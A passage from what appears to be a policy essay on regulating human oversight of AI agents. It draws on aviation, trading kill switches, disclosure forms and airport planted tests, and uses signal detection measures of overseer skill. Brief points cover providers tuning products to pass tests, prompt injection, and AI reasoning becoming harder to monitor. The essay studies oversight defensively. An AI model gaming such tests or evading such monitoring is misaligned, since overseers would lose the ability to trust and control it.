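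The remedy was a software update to the interface, with more prominent alerts and stricter attention checks. Four months later, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened another into whether the update worked. In a preliminary count, it found 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. That number alone doesn't show that the update failed, since the update applied to two million cars and NHTSA did not compare crash rates. But NHTSA had also tested cars at its own research centre with the driver-facing camera covered, and found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.

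Drivers also had to turn on part of the remedy themselves, a new function that slowed the car noticeably when Autopilot switched off, to alert them. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated driving, told Fortune (2024) that he struggled to believe much analysis supported the changes. NHTSA had left the design to Tesla, as advocates of outcome rules recommend, but there was no agreed measure of driver attention for the new design to meet.

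### Stopping a trading algorithm

Trading algorithms are the closest precedent for AI agents. They act on a firm's behalf, with real money, too fast for a person to approve each step. Since January 2018, EU rules have required investment firms that use them to have a "kill functionality", which can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. Firms must be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client behind each order. Both the trader in charge and a separate risk control function must monitor trading in real time, and the monitoring system must generate alerts within five seconds of a problem.

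These rules specify what the controls must do and let the firm decide how they look. An authority can still check that the controls work by asking the firm to cancel test orders and by timing an alert. Requiring a second person to monitor trading also addresses the conflict that coding-agent users face, since a risk officer isn't the person trying to complete the trade.

The American firm Knight Capital's losses on 1 August 2012 show why speed matters. The firm introduced new trading software but failed to install it on one of eight servers, where an obsolete program started running and kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes Knight made some 4 million trades and lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

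Before the market opened that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the trouble started, engineers removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which spread the fault to them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Knight $12 million under a rule that already required firms to control such risks.

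A button that cancels unexecuted orders would have only partly helped Knight, because most of its orders were executed almost at once. The EU rules therefore also require two controls that work even if nobody is reading email: limits on order size, and an automatic cut-off that stops an algorithm when it repeats itself too often and keeps it off until a person switches it back on.

In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. Fixed automatic limits blocked $255 billion of it. A pop-up listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader overrode it. An algorithm then sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. The limits and the cancellation prevented more than 99% of the mistaken sales, while the pop-up, which relied on the trader to reconsider, prevented none. British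 regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024.

### Forms and devices that people tried first

American banks must tell customers how they share personal information. Their early notices were long and legalistic, so federal agencies hired specialists in 2004 to develop a one-sheet form through interviews with consumers. They then tested it on about 1,000 people against three alternatives, including the kind of notice banks were already sending. A version that set out the bank's practices in a table did best overall, and eight agencies adopted it in 2009 as an optional model form. The standard format later let researchers led by Lorrie Cranor use software to compare the notices of more than 6,000 institutions, and they found some that appeared not to offer choices the law required.

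Mortgage forms show how testing can reveal a bad idea. In the early 2000s, the US housing department wanted brokers to disclose their compensation to borrowers. Economists at the Federal Trade Commission tested the disclosure on more than 500 recent mortgage customers and found that it led more of them to choose the more expensive of two loans. The information was true, and a legislator would probably have thought it could only help.

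The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau followed the same method when it redesigned the main mortgage forms. It revised drafts through several rounds of interviews, then tested the new forms against the old ones in a study of 858 people. Those with the new forms did 29% better on questions about the loans. Lenders had to use the new forms starting in October 2015. In a review five years later, the bureau found that the evidence leaned towards the forms helping people find and compare key terms, but it was less clear whether borrowers shopped around more.

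These results come from people who sat down to read a form and answer questions about it, unlike a clerk with 300 invoices or a borrower with a stack of papers to sign. The tests can show that a design is easier to understand, but not that people will keep reading it after seeing it many times.

Medical device regulators mostly require testing and leave the design to the manufacturer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to check that devices meet users' needs under real or simulated conditions. For devices where a mistake could cause serious harm, its 2016 guidance recommends that at least 15 people from each user group, such as nurses or patients, try the critical tasks. The manufacturer records every error and near miss, asks participants what went wrong, and changes the design or justifies leaving it alone. The FDA sets no pass mark. This is a management rule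 applied to an interface, and it allows an insulin pump and a defibrillator to have very different designs.

A usability test with 15 people works well for finding confusing labels but poorly for measuring rare mistakes. If 5% of users would make a particular error, there is a 54% chance that at least one of the 15 makes it. Short sessions also miss approval fatigue, so a test with ten prompts would make an interface look much better than Anthropic's longer sessions did.

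Prescribing an untested design went badly in medicine. An international standard from the early 2000s recommended short melodies for hospital alarms, each for a different kind of problem. Nobody had checked whether staff could learn them, and later studies found that nurses confused them. One of the doctors who had helped create the melodies apologised in a medical journal in 2008. An amendment in 2020 introduced better sounds that researchers had tested.

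### How AI agents compare

Prescription seems to work best when the task is stable. Pilots have needed to know about engine fires for as long as airliners have had engines, so a red warning light for them does not go out of date. The way people supervise coding agents changed substantially between January and August 2026, when Anthropic replaced manual approval as the default. But parts of an agent's work are stable. Money will still leave the wholesaler's account through a bank, and a changed account number will remain a sign of fraud. Rules about stopping an agent, capping its spending or recording who authorised it depend less on how the agent works than rules about prompts do.

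Cockpit rules are also written for trained users. The 2013 rule applies to crews "trained in their use", and airlines must provide that training. The wholesaler can pay to train its clerk, but nobody trains a person who buys a shopping agent, and providers have a reason to advertise that no training is necessary, much as Boeing did with the MAX. For untrained users, the model forms are a better precedent than the cockpit if the tests include long sessions and repeated prompts.

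Researchers can test agent interfaces before adoption with a hundred or a thousand participants, as Anthropic's experiment and Yan's show, but the process can be slow. The privacy notice took about five years from the first research to the final rule. An approval screen issued now after the same process would have been designed at first for the agents of 2021. A regulator could test faster and reuse a provider's own experiments, but it would still have to choose features that are likely to outlast the product it tested.

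Aviation also learns from accidents in a way the AI industry doesn't yet. Investigators independent of both Boeing and the FAA recovered the flight recorders, reconstructed what the pilots saw and published recommendations within months of the second crash. For damage done by AI agents, the public record consists largely of what users choose to report, such as the 290 file-damage reports researchers collected. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. This is useful, but the invoice agent probably falls outside that category, and a provider's report is not an independent investigation.

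Even good rules need regular revision. The original cockpit alert rule, which took effect in 1977, prescribed coloured lights and didn't require limits on nuisance alerts, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FAA Updating Flight Crew Alerting Standards* (2009). The FAA didn't amend it until 2010, by which time it considered newer combinations of sound, text and vibration more effective than the prescribed lights. The UN has updated its rule on automated lane keeping much more quickly. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* gives the original speed limit as 60 km/h in January 2021. Two years later, an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes, and governments adopted further changes in 2025.

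Even a two-year cycle would be too slow for agents, since it would have left the approval prompts of early 2026 in force until 2028. The trading rules have needed less updating on this point because they require a firm to be able to cancel its orders without specifying the control it uses.

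## Can the results of human oversight be measured well enough to enforce?

An authority can check a trading firm's kill function by ordering a test and timing it. It is much harder to find out whether the wholesaler's clerk would notice a false invoice on a busy Friday, but an outcome rule requires a way to measure this. A regulator could try to measure the harm the overseer fails to prevent, the overseer's performance, or the overseer's understanding of the agent.

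### Harm, performance and understanding

People oversee agents to prevent harm, so harm seems the natural thing to measure. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, similarly looks for a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes".

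But serious harm is usually rare, and it takes many actions without harm to show that it is. Suppose a law allowed at most one serious harm per 1,000 actions. If an agent caused harm at that rate, the chance of 3,000 actions without harm would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. A firm therefore needs about 3,000 actions without harm to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence. If one harm occurs, it needs about 4,700 actions in total.

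A clerk who approved every invoice would meet a limit of one loss per 1,000 payments, because only about two of the 3,600 invoices that the wholesaler's agent handles each year are false. Testing that limit looks feasible, since the agent handles 3,000 invoices in ten months. A limit of one loss per 10,000 payments would be strict enough to rule that clerk out, but the firm would need about 30,000 payments without a loss to show that it complied. That would take more than eight years, and the provider would probably have replaced the agent several times by then. The number of losses also depends on how many fraudsters happen to write to the wholesaler, which the clerk doesn't control.

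The EU's AI Act puts more weight on what overseers understand about the system and about their own tendency to trust it. A firm could test this with a quiz, which would at least identify any clerk who doesn't know what the agent does with a changed bank account. But people can understand a risk and still miss it. The programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues missed most of the hidden faults even after a warning about the limits of the automatic checks.

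Performance is the most promising of the three, because a regulator can test it without waiting for a disaster or having to know what the overseer is thinking. It includes the catch rate, the false alarm rate and the time to stop, which is how long the overseer takes to halt an agent after something goes wrong. Time to stop is the easiest to measure, because a firm can stage a fault and time the response. Each drill produces a duration, which is more informative than a pass or a fail. The catch rate and the false alarm rate only make sense together.

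### Suspicion and skill

Signal detection theory is a standard way to separate an overseer's ability to recognize harmful actions from a general tendency to refuse. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to the supervision of AI. In the theory, each action looks suspicious to the overseer to some degree, and the overseer refuses those above a threshold. Harmful actions look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, so any threshold lets through some harmful actions or stops some harmless ones.

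The distance between the two groups, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures ability. In the simplest version, where suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, the formula is:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84, 95% becomes 1.64 and 5% becomes −1.64. Someone who refuses harmful and harmless actions equally often has a d′ of zero, no matter how high their catch rate is.

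The table applies this to the wholesaler's clerk, with invented rates and two false invoices among 3,600 a year.

| The clerk | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ | False invoices paid a year | Genuine invoices held up a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a normal day | 80% | 5% | 2.5 | 0.4 | 180 |
| After a fraud scare | 95% | 20% | 2.5 | 0.1 | 720 |
| Refusing nearly everything | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0.1 | 3,420 |
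| With a clearer prompt | 95% | 5% | 3.3 | 0.1 | 180 |

The scare raises the catch rate from 80% to 95%, but it makes the clerk more suspicious, not better at recognising fraud, and four times as many honest suppliers have to wait. The clearer prompt reaches the same catch rate without delaying those extra suppliers. Under a rule that set only a catch rate, the last three rows would count as equally good.

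The sample outcome rule introduced at the start requires at least 95 catches in 100 and at most 2 false alarms in 100, which takes a very high d′ of about 3.7. In Yan's experiment, people who approved each of the assistant's actions individually blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones and 5.9% of the required ones, for a d′ of about 1.8. Anthropic reported no false alarm rate for its 1,053 testers, so nobody can calculate their d′. If they refused harmless commands as often as ordinary Claude Code users refuse prompts, which is 3% of the time, their d′ was about 0.8. If they refused harmless commands at the same 13.6% rate as harmful ones, they did no better than chance.

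People also become less inclined to report a target when targets are rare, so they catch fewer of them and raise fewer false alarms, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening. The experiments typically compared searches in which 2% and 50% of the images contained a target. At the wholesaler, only 0.06% of invoices are false, so a laboratory test in which half the invoices are false would make the clerk look much better at catching them than the clerk is at work.

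### Checklists and experiments

A regulator could enforce the AI Act's oversight article with a checklist. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a hypothetical one with items taken straight from the Act, such as whether there is a stop button, whether the overseer has received training, and whether the overseer has been told about automation bias. An auditor could work through it in an afternoon, but the wholesaler could tick every box with a clerk who approves everything. The list could also grow without end, since someone could always add an item on the overseer's skills or shift length.

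The alternative is an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers count the errors they catch. This produces evidence about oversight itself, but it needs people who know how to run studies with human subjects, and a forty-person firm can't run one. The experiment may also need repeating whenever the provider updates the system or the staff change, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. Langer and colleagues argue that questions such as which explanations help overseers may need several studies and a careful synthesis of their results.

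Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. That would save money, but it would miss the dangerous case, in which a firm clearly passes the checklist even though its clerk catches no errors. It would be better to run experiments on a random sample of the firms that pass.

Their paper argues a position without data, but it identifies a real difficulty with the Act. Some of the risks the Act covers have no agreed right answer. Researchers define fairness in several ways, for instance, and no system can satisfy every definition at once. Without testable standards, small firms may avoid AI because they can't tell whether they comply, while bolder firms can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible.

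A week-long seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, produced a wider set of measures in the summer of 2025. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025) groups them by what they describe. The last column applies them to the invoice agent.

| Level | Examples from the seminar | At the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Documentation, costs | Hours the clerk spends on oversight |
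| Overseer | Knowledge, motivation, mental workload | Whether the clerk knows how invoice fraud works |
| AI system | Performance with and without oversight | False invoices paid with and without the clerk |
| Support tools | How well they detect problems | Share of changed accounts that trigger an alert |
| Intervention | Time to resolution, adherence to protocol | Minutes from an alert to a cancelled payment |

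Most of these describe conditions for good oversight and would suit a management rule. The comparison with and without oversight comes closest to measuring a result. It also avoids crediting the overseer with the software's work. Anthropic's testers, for example, would have added very little to its classifier's catch rate.

The seminar's legal working group noted that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a value judgment. Tests might show that a clerk catches 80% of false invoices, but a legislator still has to decide whether 80% is enough. The participants also planned a software toolkit to make oversight testable.

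### False bombs in real luggage

Airports already measure human oversight while people work. Screeners check X-ray images of bags for guns, knives and bombs, but a screener may go a whole career without seeing a real bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, a form of planted test. The software adds a stored image of a weapon to the X-ray images of some passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button. If the software added the weapon, it reports this immediately, and the screener examines the image again with the weapon removed. Otherwise, staff search the bag.

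The idea behind threat image projection is older than airport screening. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces it to a 1964 work by Broadbent that discusses radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Many countries require the system, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). The EU requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff based on their scores.

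For a long time there was little public evidence that the scores reflected how well screeners catch real threats. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examined four years of records from one European airport, covering about 1.2 million planted threats and 728 screeners. It compared the scores with results from covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of these items on average. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted threats had almost 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. From a baseline of 79%, that corresponds to catching about 85%.

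Scores on planted threats predicted performance on real objects, though far from perfectly. They also overstated it, since screeners caught a larger share of planted threats than of smuggled ones. A regulator could reasonably use such scores to compare screeners or interfaces, but shouldn't assume that someone who catches 90% of planted threats will catch 90% of real ones.

Planted tests can also show when attention fades. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study of screeners' planted-test records in which catch rates started to fall after ten minutes under a high workload and fell faster as the shift went on. An authority could use records like these to decide how long an overseer should work without a break.

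The tests may improve the performance they measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for rare letters hidden among similar shapes. In one of four experiments, adding planted trials raised the share of rare letters students found in ordinary trials from 68.7% to 74.4%, with no rise in false alarms. The benefit seemed to come mainly from making targets feel less rare, although telling students what they had missed also helped. Becker and colleagues cite research that found a similar improvement at airports that adopted threat image projection, but the performance data are classified, so outsiders can't check how large the improvement was.

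The invoice agent could work in much the same way. Its software would plant a false invoice in the mail and show the clerk the usual prompt. If the clerk approved it, the software would withhold the payment and explain what the clerk had missed. The wholesaler would have to keep running the tests, because the catch rate measured during them probably overstates how well the clerk would do without them.

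### How many tests are enough

Even a well-designed test gives an uncertain answer if it has too few trials. Anthropic's testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands. The 95% interval for their catch rate runs from 11.6% to 15.8% by the Wilson method, a standard formula that also works for small samples. If the wholesaler plants 20 false invoices in a year and the clerk catches 16, the catch rate is 80%. But the interval runs from 58% to 92%, so the clerk could be mediocre or very good.

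A precise legal threshold would therefore produce many wrong verdicts. The table shows how often a clerk would pass a test that requires a score of at least 95%.

| Clerk's true catch rate | Passes with 20 tests (19 catches needed) | Passes with 100 tests (95 catches needed) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 74% | 62% |
| 90% | 39% | 6% |
| 80% | 7% | Almost never |

If the standard is to catch 95% of planted invoices, a clerk who catches only 90% will still pass a 20-invoice test about four times in ten. With 100 invoices that clerk will usually fail, but so will more than a third of clerks who just meet the standard. If the law instead required firms to prove with 95% confidence that their clerk catches at least 95%, the clerk would have to catch 59 planted invoices in a row.

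Twenty tests are enough, though, to tell working oversight from useless oversight. If the pass mark were 10 catches out of 20, a clerk who catches 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, would pass about once in 9,000 attempts, and a clerk who catches 80% would fail about once in 1,800. A regulator could enforce a low minimum like this at a small firm, but not a standard that depends on telling good oversight from very good oversight.

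Fair judgments about individuals need more data. Buser and colleagues calculated how many planted threats each screener had to see before the scores were reliable, reflecting real differences between screeners more than luck. For a reliability of 0.8, the lowest value they recommend when a score has consequences for the person, the airport needed an average of 214 tests per screener, and for 0.9 it needed 481. If the wholesaler planted tests at the airport's rate of 2.9% of images, the clerk would see about 104 a year and take about two years to reach 214. The airport figures depend on how much its screeners differed and may not fit clerks, but they are a good reason not to discipline anyone over a handful of missed tests.

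Pooling test results across customers solves much of this problem for the provider. If 1,000 customers each run 20 tests a year and their clerks catch 80% overall, the margin of error is less than one percentage point, though it is somewhat wider in practice because clerks in the same firm tend to perform alike. The provider can learn a lot from this result about the approval screen that all these clerks use, but very little about the wholesaler's clerk. The result is still valuable because the provider designs the screen and can change it for everyone.

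However, better design can make testing harder. If the agent asks the clerk only about changed bank accounts, the clerk may see one or two real prompts a month. Twenty planted tests a year would then make up about half of all prompts, and the clerk would become far more suspicious than a clerk at a firm without tests. A regulator would have to accept fewer tests per firm and rely more on pooled results.

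### What planted tests can miss

Overseers may learn to recognise the tests. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners judged about a third of projected images unrealistic. At the airport they examined, scores rose over the four years, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of the rise came from real improvement rather than familiarity with the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of them, starting with the easiest, once the average score approaches 90%. Realism should be easier to achieve with invoices than with X-rays, because a tester can copy a false invoice that recently fooled somebody. An occasional covert test from outside the system would show how far the regular scores are inflated.

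It is harder to prepare overseers for kinds of errors that nobody thought to plant. When Becker and colleagues had students search for two different letters but planted only one of them, the students got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a later experiment suggested a possible reason: people looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen planted most often. A clerk who practises on changed bank accounts might likewise get no better at spotting invoices for goods that nobody ordered. Adding new kinds of fraud to the tests as they appear would help, but only after someone has suffered the first loss. For harms too rare or strange to test, a firm needs protection that doesn't depend on the overseer noticing anything, such as a daily payment limit.

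Langer and colleagues' concern that results depend on context applies more to laboratory studies than to planted tests, which take place during the clerk's real work, with the usual interruptions and an impatient director. But planted tests need a correct answer. A tester can send the wholesaler's hiring agent an application from an invented candidate who clearly meets every requirement, arrange for the agent to reject it, and see whether the manager objects. This would catch a manager who never opens an application. It wouldn't show whether the manager treats borderline candidates fairly, because people disagree about the right decision in those cases.

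Counting false alarms would stop a firm from achieving a high catch rate by refusing almost everything, but airports are a poor model for how to count them. The system that Buser and colleagues studied recorded how many bags screeners rejected. Many of those bags contained too much liquid, or electronics that passengers should have taken out, so nobody could work out the false alarm rate. The wholesaler could count false alarms more easily. Nearly all its invoices are genuine, so ordinary work supplies thousands of harmless cases a year, and a supplier will soon call to complain if a needless refusal delays its payment. The firm would have to record these complaints honestly, since a clerk under pressure could reclassify a needless refusal as a sensible precaution.

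### Who could run the tests

The provider can run planted tests most easily because it already controls the prompt, can make sure that a false payment never reaches the bank, and can collect results from thousands of customers. But it also has the strongest reason to choose easy tests, and if it knows when a test is coming, it could tune its product to pass, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines for emissions tests.

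Someone else should therefore write the tests. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends using a large library of threats that represents what screeners need to find, and allowing for how difficult each threat is. Banks see new invoice frauds before most of their customers do, so a scheme run by banks, insurers or a trade association could maintain a similar library of frauds and send new examples to every provider. The wholesaler would get tests it could not have written itself, and customers could compare competing products on the same examples.

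A regulator doesn't have the staff to test every small firm, and has little need to. It could inspect the pooled results and check them independently, as covert tests check the scores at airports. It could email a sample of willing firms false invoices that the provider's software has no record of, and arrange for the bank to block any payment. It could also hire testers to use a product, as Anthropic did, and count the false alarms as well. For shopping agents in private homes, hired testers may be the only practical check, because there is no employer to agree to the tests and few people would want their own agent to try to trick them.

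## What could a law require without fixing a poor design in place?

Pooled test results could show a regulator how many false invoices clerks stop with a given product, but a law would still have to attach some consequence to that number. Legislators have options between writing the approval prompt themselves and telling providers to be careful. They can require functions, evidence or publication, test what users understand, let an approved design expire, or change who pays for a mistake.

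### For and against specific duties

The financial industry group GFMA argued against specific duties in its July 2026 reply to the FSB's draft practices. It said that rigid expectations tied to a technology "would quickly become obsolete" and that firms' methods of governing agents are too new to lock in. It wanted supervisors to judge human oversight by whether it works, not by whether a review step exists on paper. For low-risk uses, it thought automated alerts and independent tests might be more practical than manual checks that add nothing.

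Claude Code's switch away from manual approval as the default supports much of this. But GFMA didn't propose a way to measure whether oversight works. It also wanted each firm to decide how much a given use of AI matters, and it wanted the FSB to present detailed documentation as an example rather than an expectation. A supervisor who judged oversight by its effects would need that documentation.

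DECO (2025), a Portuguese consumer organisation, wants more specific duties. It argues that contracts made through chatbots and virtual assistants need their own rules, because people often don't realise they have agreed to anything, or default settings have misled them. It asks for explicit consent mechanisms, among other rights.

The European Law Institute, an association of legal scholars and practitioners, has drafted model rules for "digital assistants" that make contracts for consumers. Article 6 requires the supplier to let the consumer confirm or object to what the assistant does, or opt out entirely (ELI, 2025). Consumers can't negotiate with a software company or commission an experiment, so a specific right may help them more than a promise of good outcomes. At the institute's webinar on the rules, Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission warned that some provisions may be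 too rigid and could undermine innovation. Article 6 leaves suppliers some choice, but consumers would get little from a right to object that expired after thirty seconds.

DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a technology trade association, also opposed a general duty of "fairness by design" as too vague. It can consistently reject both kinds of rule because it thinks existing law is enough. Cihon argues in *Chilling autonomy* that laws on AI, liability, consumer protection and cybercrime already give policymakers ways to steer developers towards agents that people can oversee. Relying on these laws would avoid writing a new design into law, but the Amazon case showed how slowly general laws can work.

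### How a design gets stuck

Certification can keep an old design in use after a better one is found. Suppose a provider spends $80,000 and six months getting its approval screen certified. A year later, its engineers design a screen that would stop more false invoices. Certifying the new screen would take another $80,000 and six months, while the provider can go on selling the old one without recertifying it. If customers won't pay more for the new screen and the provider doesn't bear their losses from false invoices, it will probably keep the old one.

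Lawmakers also copy one another. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) collected 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings, and found their wording remarkably consistent. Twenty of them, including the GDPR and laws in Brazil, Kenya and Mauritius, restrict decisions made solely by machines. If a copied phrase turns out to be a mistake, amending the original leaves the copies in force. Private firms copy standards too, for example when an insurer's questionnaire includes a question about whether a person approves every payment.

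Providers may keep a design that no law requires because they fear being blamed for deviating from it. When a clerk approves a false invoice, few people will blame the prompt if it came from official guidance, but if the provider designed its own, someone will ask why it ignored the guidance, even if its design stops twice as many false invoices. GFMA feared that the FSB's case studies would turn into expectations in this way. DIGITALEUROPE predicts "defensive over-compliance" if firms must prove their innocence.

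Firms may also find guidance harder to challenge than a law. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026) describes how an EU court dismissed Meta's challenge to a European Data Protection Board opinion because the opinion was not legally binding. Such opinions still shape what national authorities enforce. Barczentewicz wants to repeal the EU's cookie consent rule and is not a neutral observer of the Board, but guidance that was too lax would be just as hard to challenge.

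### Required functions without a required screen

A law can require that an overseer be able to stop an agent, limit its spending, cancel its pending actions and see a record of what it did, without prescribing how the controls look. The EU's trading rules already do this for kill functions. *Algorithmic Contracts and Consumer Law* (University of Reading, 2023) notes that the European Law Institute's project proposed that users of consumer assistants be able to set the assistant's parameters and learn which ones the supplier has set in advance. A monthly spending limit would be one such parameter.

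EU law goes further and requires an undo control. Consumers who have a right to withdraw from a contract they made online must be able to do so with a button, as Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* explains. This rule prescribes part of the interface, but it is unlikely to become outdated while the right of withdrawal exists.

The law should define what must happen after someone uses a required function. For a stop control, the wording could be: "Within five seconds of a stop instruction, neither the agent nor any program it has given a task may start a new payment." An inspector could test that with a stopwatch. For logs, the law should require a record of the agent's actions and the documents it used. It shouldn't depend on models' visible reasoning, which is becoming a weaker basis for oversight, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*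 (2026).

The main weakness of this approach is that most of these functions do nothing until somebody notices a problem. A clerk who mistakes a false invoice for a real one has no reason to press stop. Of the four functions, only the spending limit works when nobody is paying attention. Even then, a limit of $20,000 a day would still allow a false invoice for $8,000.

### Evidence before deployment

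Green would assume that human oversight is ineffective and wants whoever relies on it to prove otherwise, because most research suggested that people can't reliably do what the 41 policies ask of them. None of the policies required anyone to test, before deployment, how well people and the algorithm work together.

Under the proposal, a government agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all. Developers would then run quick laboratory experiments with ordinary people, fix what went wrong, and repeat the experiments with the judges or social workers who would use the system. The agency could adopt the algorithm only if it improved decisions and staff could oversee it as expected. The public or an elected body would also have to approve the agency's report, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology before city departments use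 it. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring, for example by checking whether staff overrule the algorithm more often for one racial group than another.

For commercial agents, the provider would have to produce the evidence and a regulator or independent assessor would have to review it, because a city council can't vote on every invoice program and a wholesaler using one can't run experiments. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers shows that a provider can produce such evidence at scale. Its results would have made it very hard to justify manual approval as the main safeguard.

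Green's proposal can also reduce human involvement, whereas a rule requiring approval prompts can't. Green thinks an algorithm may make most of the decisions if it has proved trustworthy and the task needs little discretion, and that too much human involvement could make those decisions worse. Paying invoices fits this description better than sentencing criminals does.

Evidence gathered before deployment goes out of date. GFMA notes that approval before deployment is not enough for systems whose abilities can change afterwards. Providers will put off improvements if every update needs a new study, but without any new studies, the evidence will soon describe a product that nobody uses. A law could require a new study only when an agent gains a new power, such as making payments when it could previously only read invoices, or when the provider substantially changes what the overseer sees.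 The law should also apply to products already on sale, or old designs would face a lower standard than new ones.

### Tests of what users understand

Willis's 2015 article *Performance-Based Consumer Law* proposes regulating what customers understand instead of what firms tell them. For example, the law might require that at least 80% of the customers who pay a particular bank fee know that it exists and how much it is when they take the action that triggers it. A regulator or outside auditor would survey a random sample of customers who had just paid the fee. A bank that fell short might have to refund some of the fees, while one that did better could wait longer for its next test.

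The attraction of testing customers' understanding is that firms would use their marketing skills to explain. Willis cites an experiment with advertisements for windows that promised savings of "up to 47%" on heating bills. About half the people who saw this claim thought that at least half of buyers would save about 47%, and the result was no different for people who saw the claim without "up to". Small print stating that buyers saved 25% on average didn't correct the impression. The advertisement would therefore fail a test of understanding, even though the small print might satisfy a disclosure rule.

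Where understanding a product takes customers more effort than it is worth, Willis would test whether they use it suitably. American regulators already do this before a prescription drug can be sold over the counter. They require a trial in which ordinary buyers choose the drug for themselves, to check whether it suits their symptoms and whether they follow the label. Willis would repeat such trials after the drug is on the market, because advertising and habits change.

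Regulators would have to choose a pass mark. One option Willis suggests is the median of a firm's competitors, which would rise as the market improves. Firms would also try to game the tests. When American regulators first measured air pollution at ground level, some factories built taller chimneys, which improved the readings without reducing emissions. For surveys, Willis recommends mixing true and false statements and interviewing a few people in depth to see whether the questions work. Willis concedes that firms might turn away customers who do badly on tests, and that useful new features could be at a disadvantage because people take time to understand them.

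For AI agents, this approach would suit standing permissions well. Many Claude Code users have written a rule that lets the agent run any Python program. A survey could ask whether they know that this rule also lets the agent delete files. If most don't, the provider would have to explain the setting better or make it narrower. The approach suits the wholesaler's clerk less well, because a clerk who knows how invoice fraud works can still miss it.

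Regulators have little experience to go on. *White paper* (King, 2023) describes a 2018 report that King, Willis and Manoj Hastak wrote for Australia's financial regulator on whether it could audit and cap consumer confusion. In 2017 Willis had proposed similar court orders for firms caught deceiving customers. Willis argued that such firms can follow detailed design instructions exactly and still deceive people (Public Citizen, *Lauren Willis Article on Ordering Firms to Eradicate Their Own Fraud*). Amazon's settlement will test that argument. But even Willis accepts, in *Consumer-Facing Competition Remedies*, that the effectiveness of orders like those proposed in 2017 "remains to be seen" in competition law.

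### A model interface that expires

A model interface could give small providers the certainty they need. A regulator would test a screen with real users, publish it, and accept it as sufficient for any provider that copied it. American banks' optional privacy notice works this way. The law could make this safe harbour lapse after two years unless new tests with current agents and frauds showed that the screen still worked. Willis's repeated drug trials apply the same principle.

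Unlike a safe harbour that expires, the EU's presumption of conformity continues by default. Providers can rely on a harmonised standard until the EU withdraws or replaces its reference to it, so a bad standard stays in force if nobody acts. Standards bodies review their documents from time to time, but they don't have to test them again with users. The committee drafting the AI Act's future standard on human oversight could still include a duty to retest.

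Expiry dates, though, create pressure to extend them. Thousands of firms could lose their protection at once, and they would all ask for an extension. Congress exempted the last versions of the Boeing 737 MAX from a requirement for modern cockpit alerts as the deadline approached. A regulator could reduce the pressure by testing the model six months before it expires and, if it fails, giving firms time to switch. The regulator would also need a budget for the tests. Without one, it would probably have to renew the old model.

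### Published results

A law could also require providers to publish their catch rates, false alarm rates and serious incidents, and let customers judge for themselves. Part of the finance industry's complaint supports this. GFMA notes that providers know far more about their AI systems than the firms buying them do, and wants providers to share standardised documents about those systems. It also wants clearer categories for AI incidents, such as prompt injection, so that firms don't report the same event differently under several regimes. GFMA did not ask for published catch rates, but the wholesaler would find them more useful than most documentation.

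Customers could compare the rates only if every provider were tested on the same examples, since a product that stops 90% of crude forgeries may be worse than one that stops 75% of clever ones.

A different problem with incident counts is that they can make a careless provider look safer than a careful one. Suppose two products each let through ten false payments. The careful provider finds and reports nine, while the careless one finds and reports only two. A regulator could check the reports against banks' fraud records. It would also need serious penalties for not publishing, because New York's hiring law showed that firms may stay silent when a bad result could be used against them.

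### Who pays after a click on "approve"

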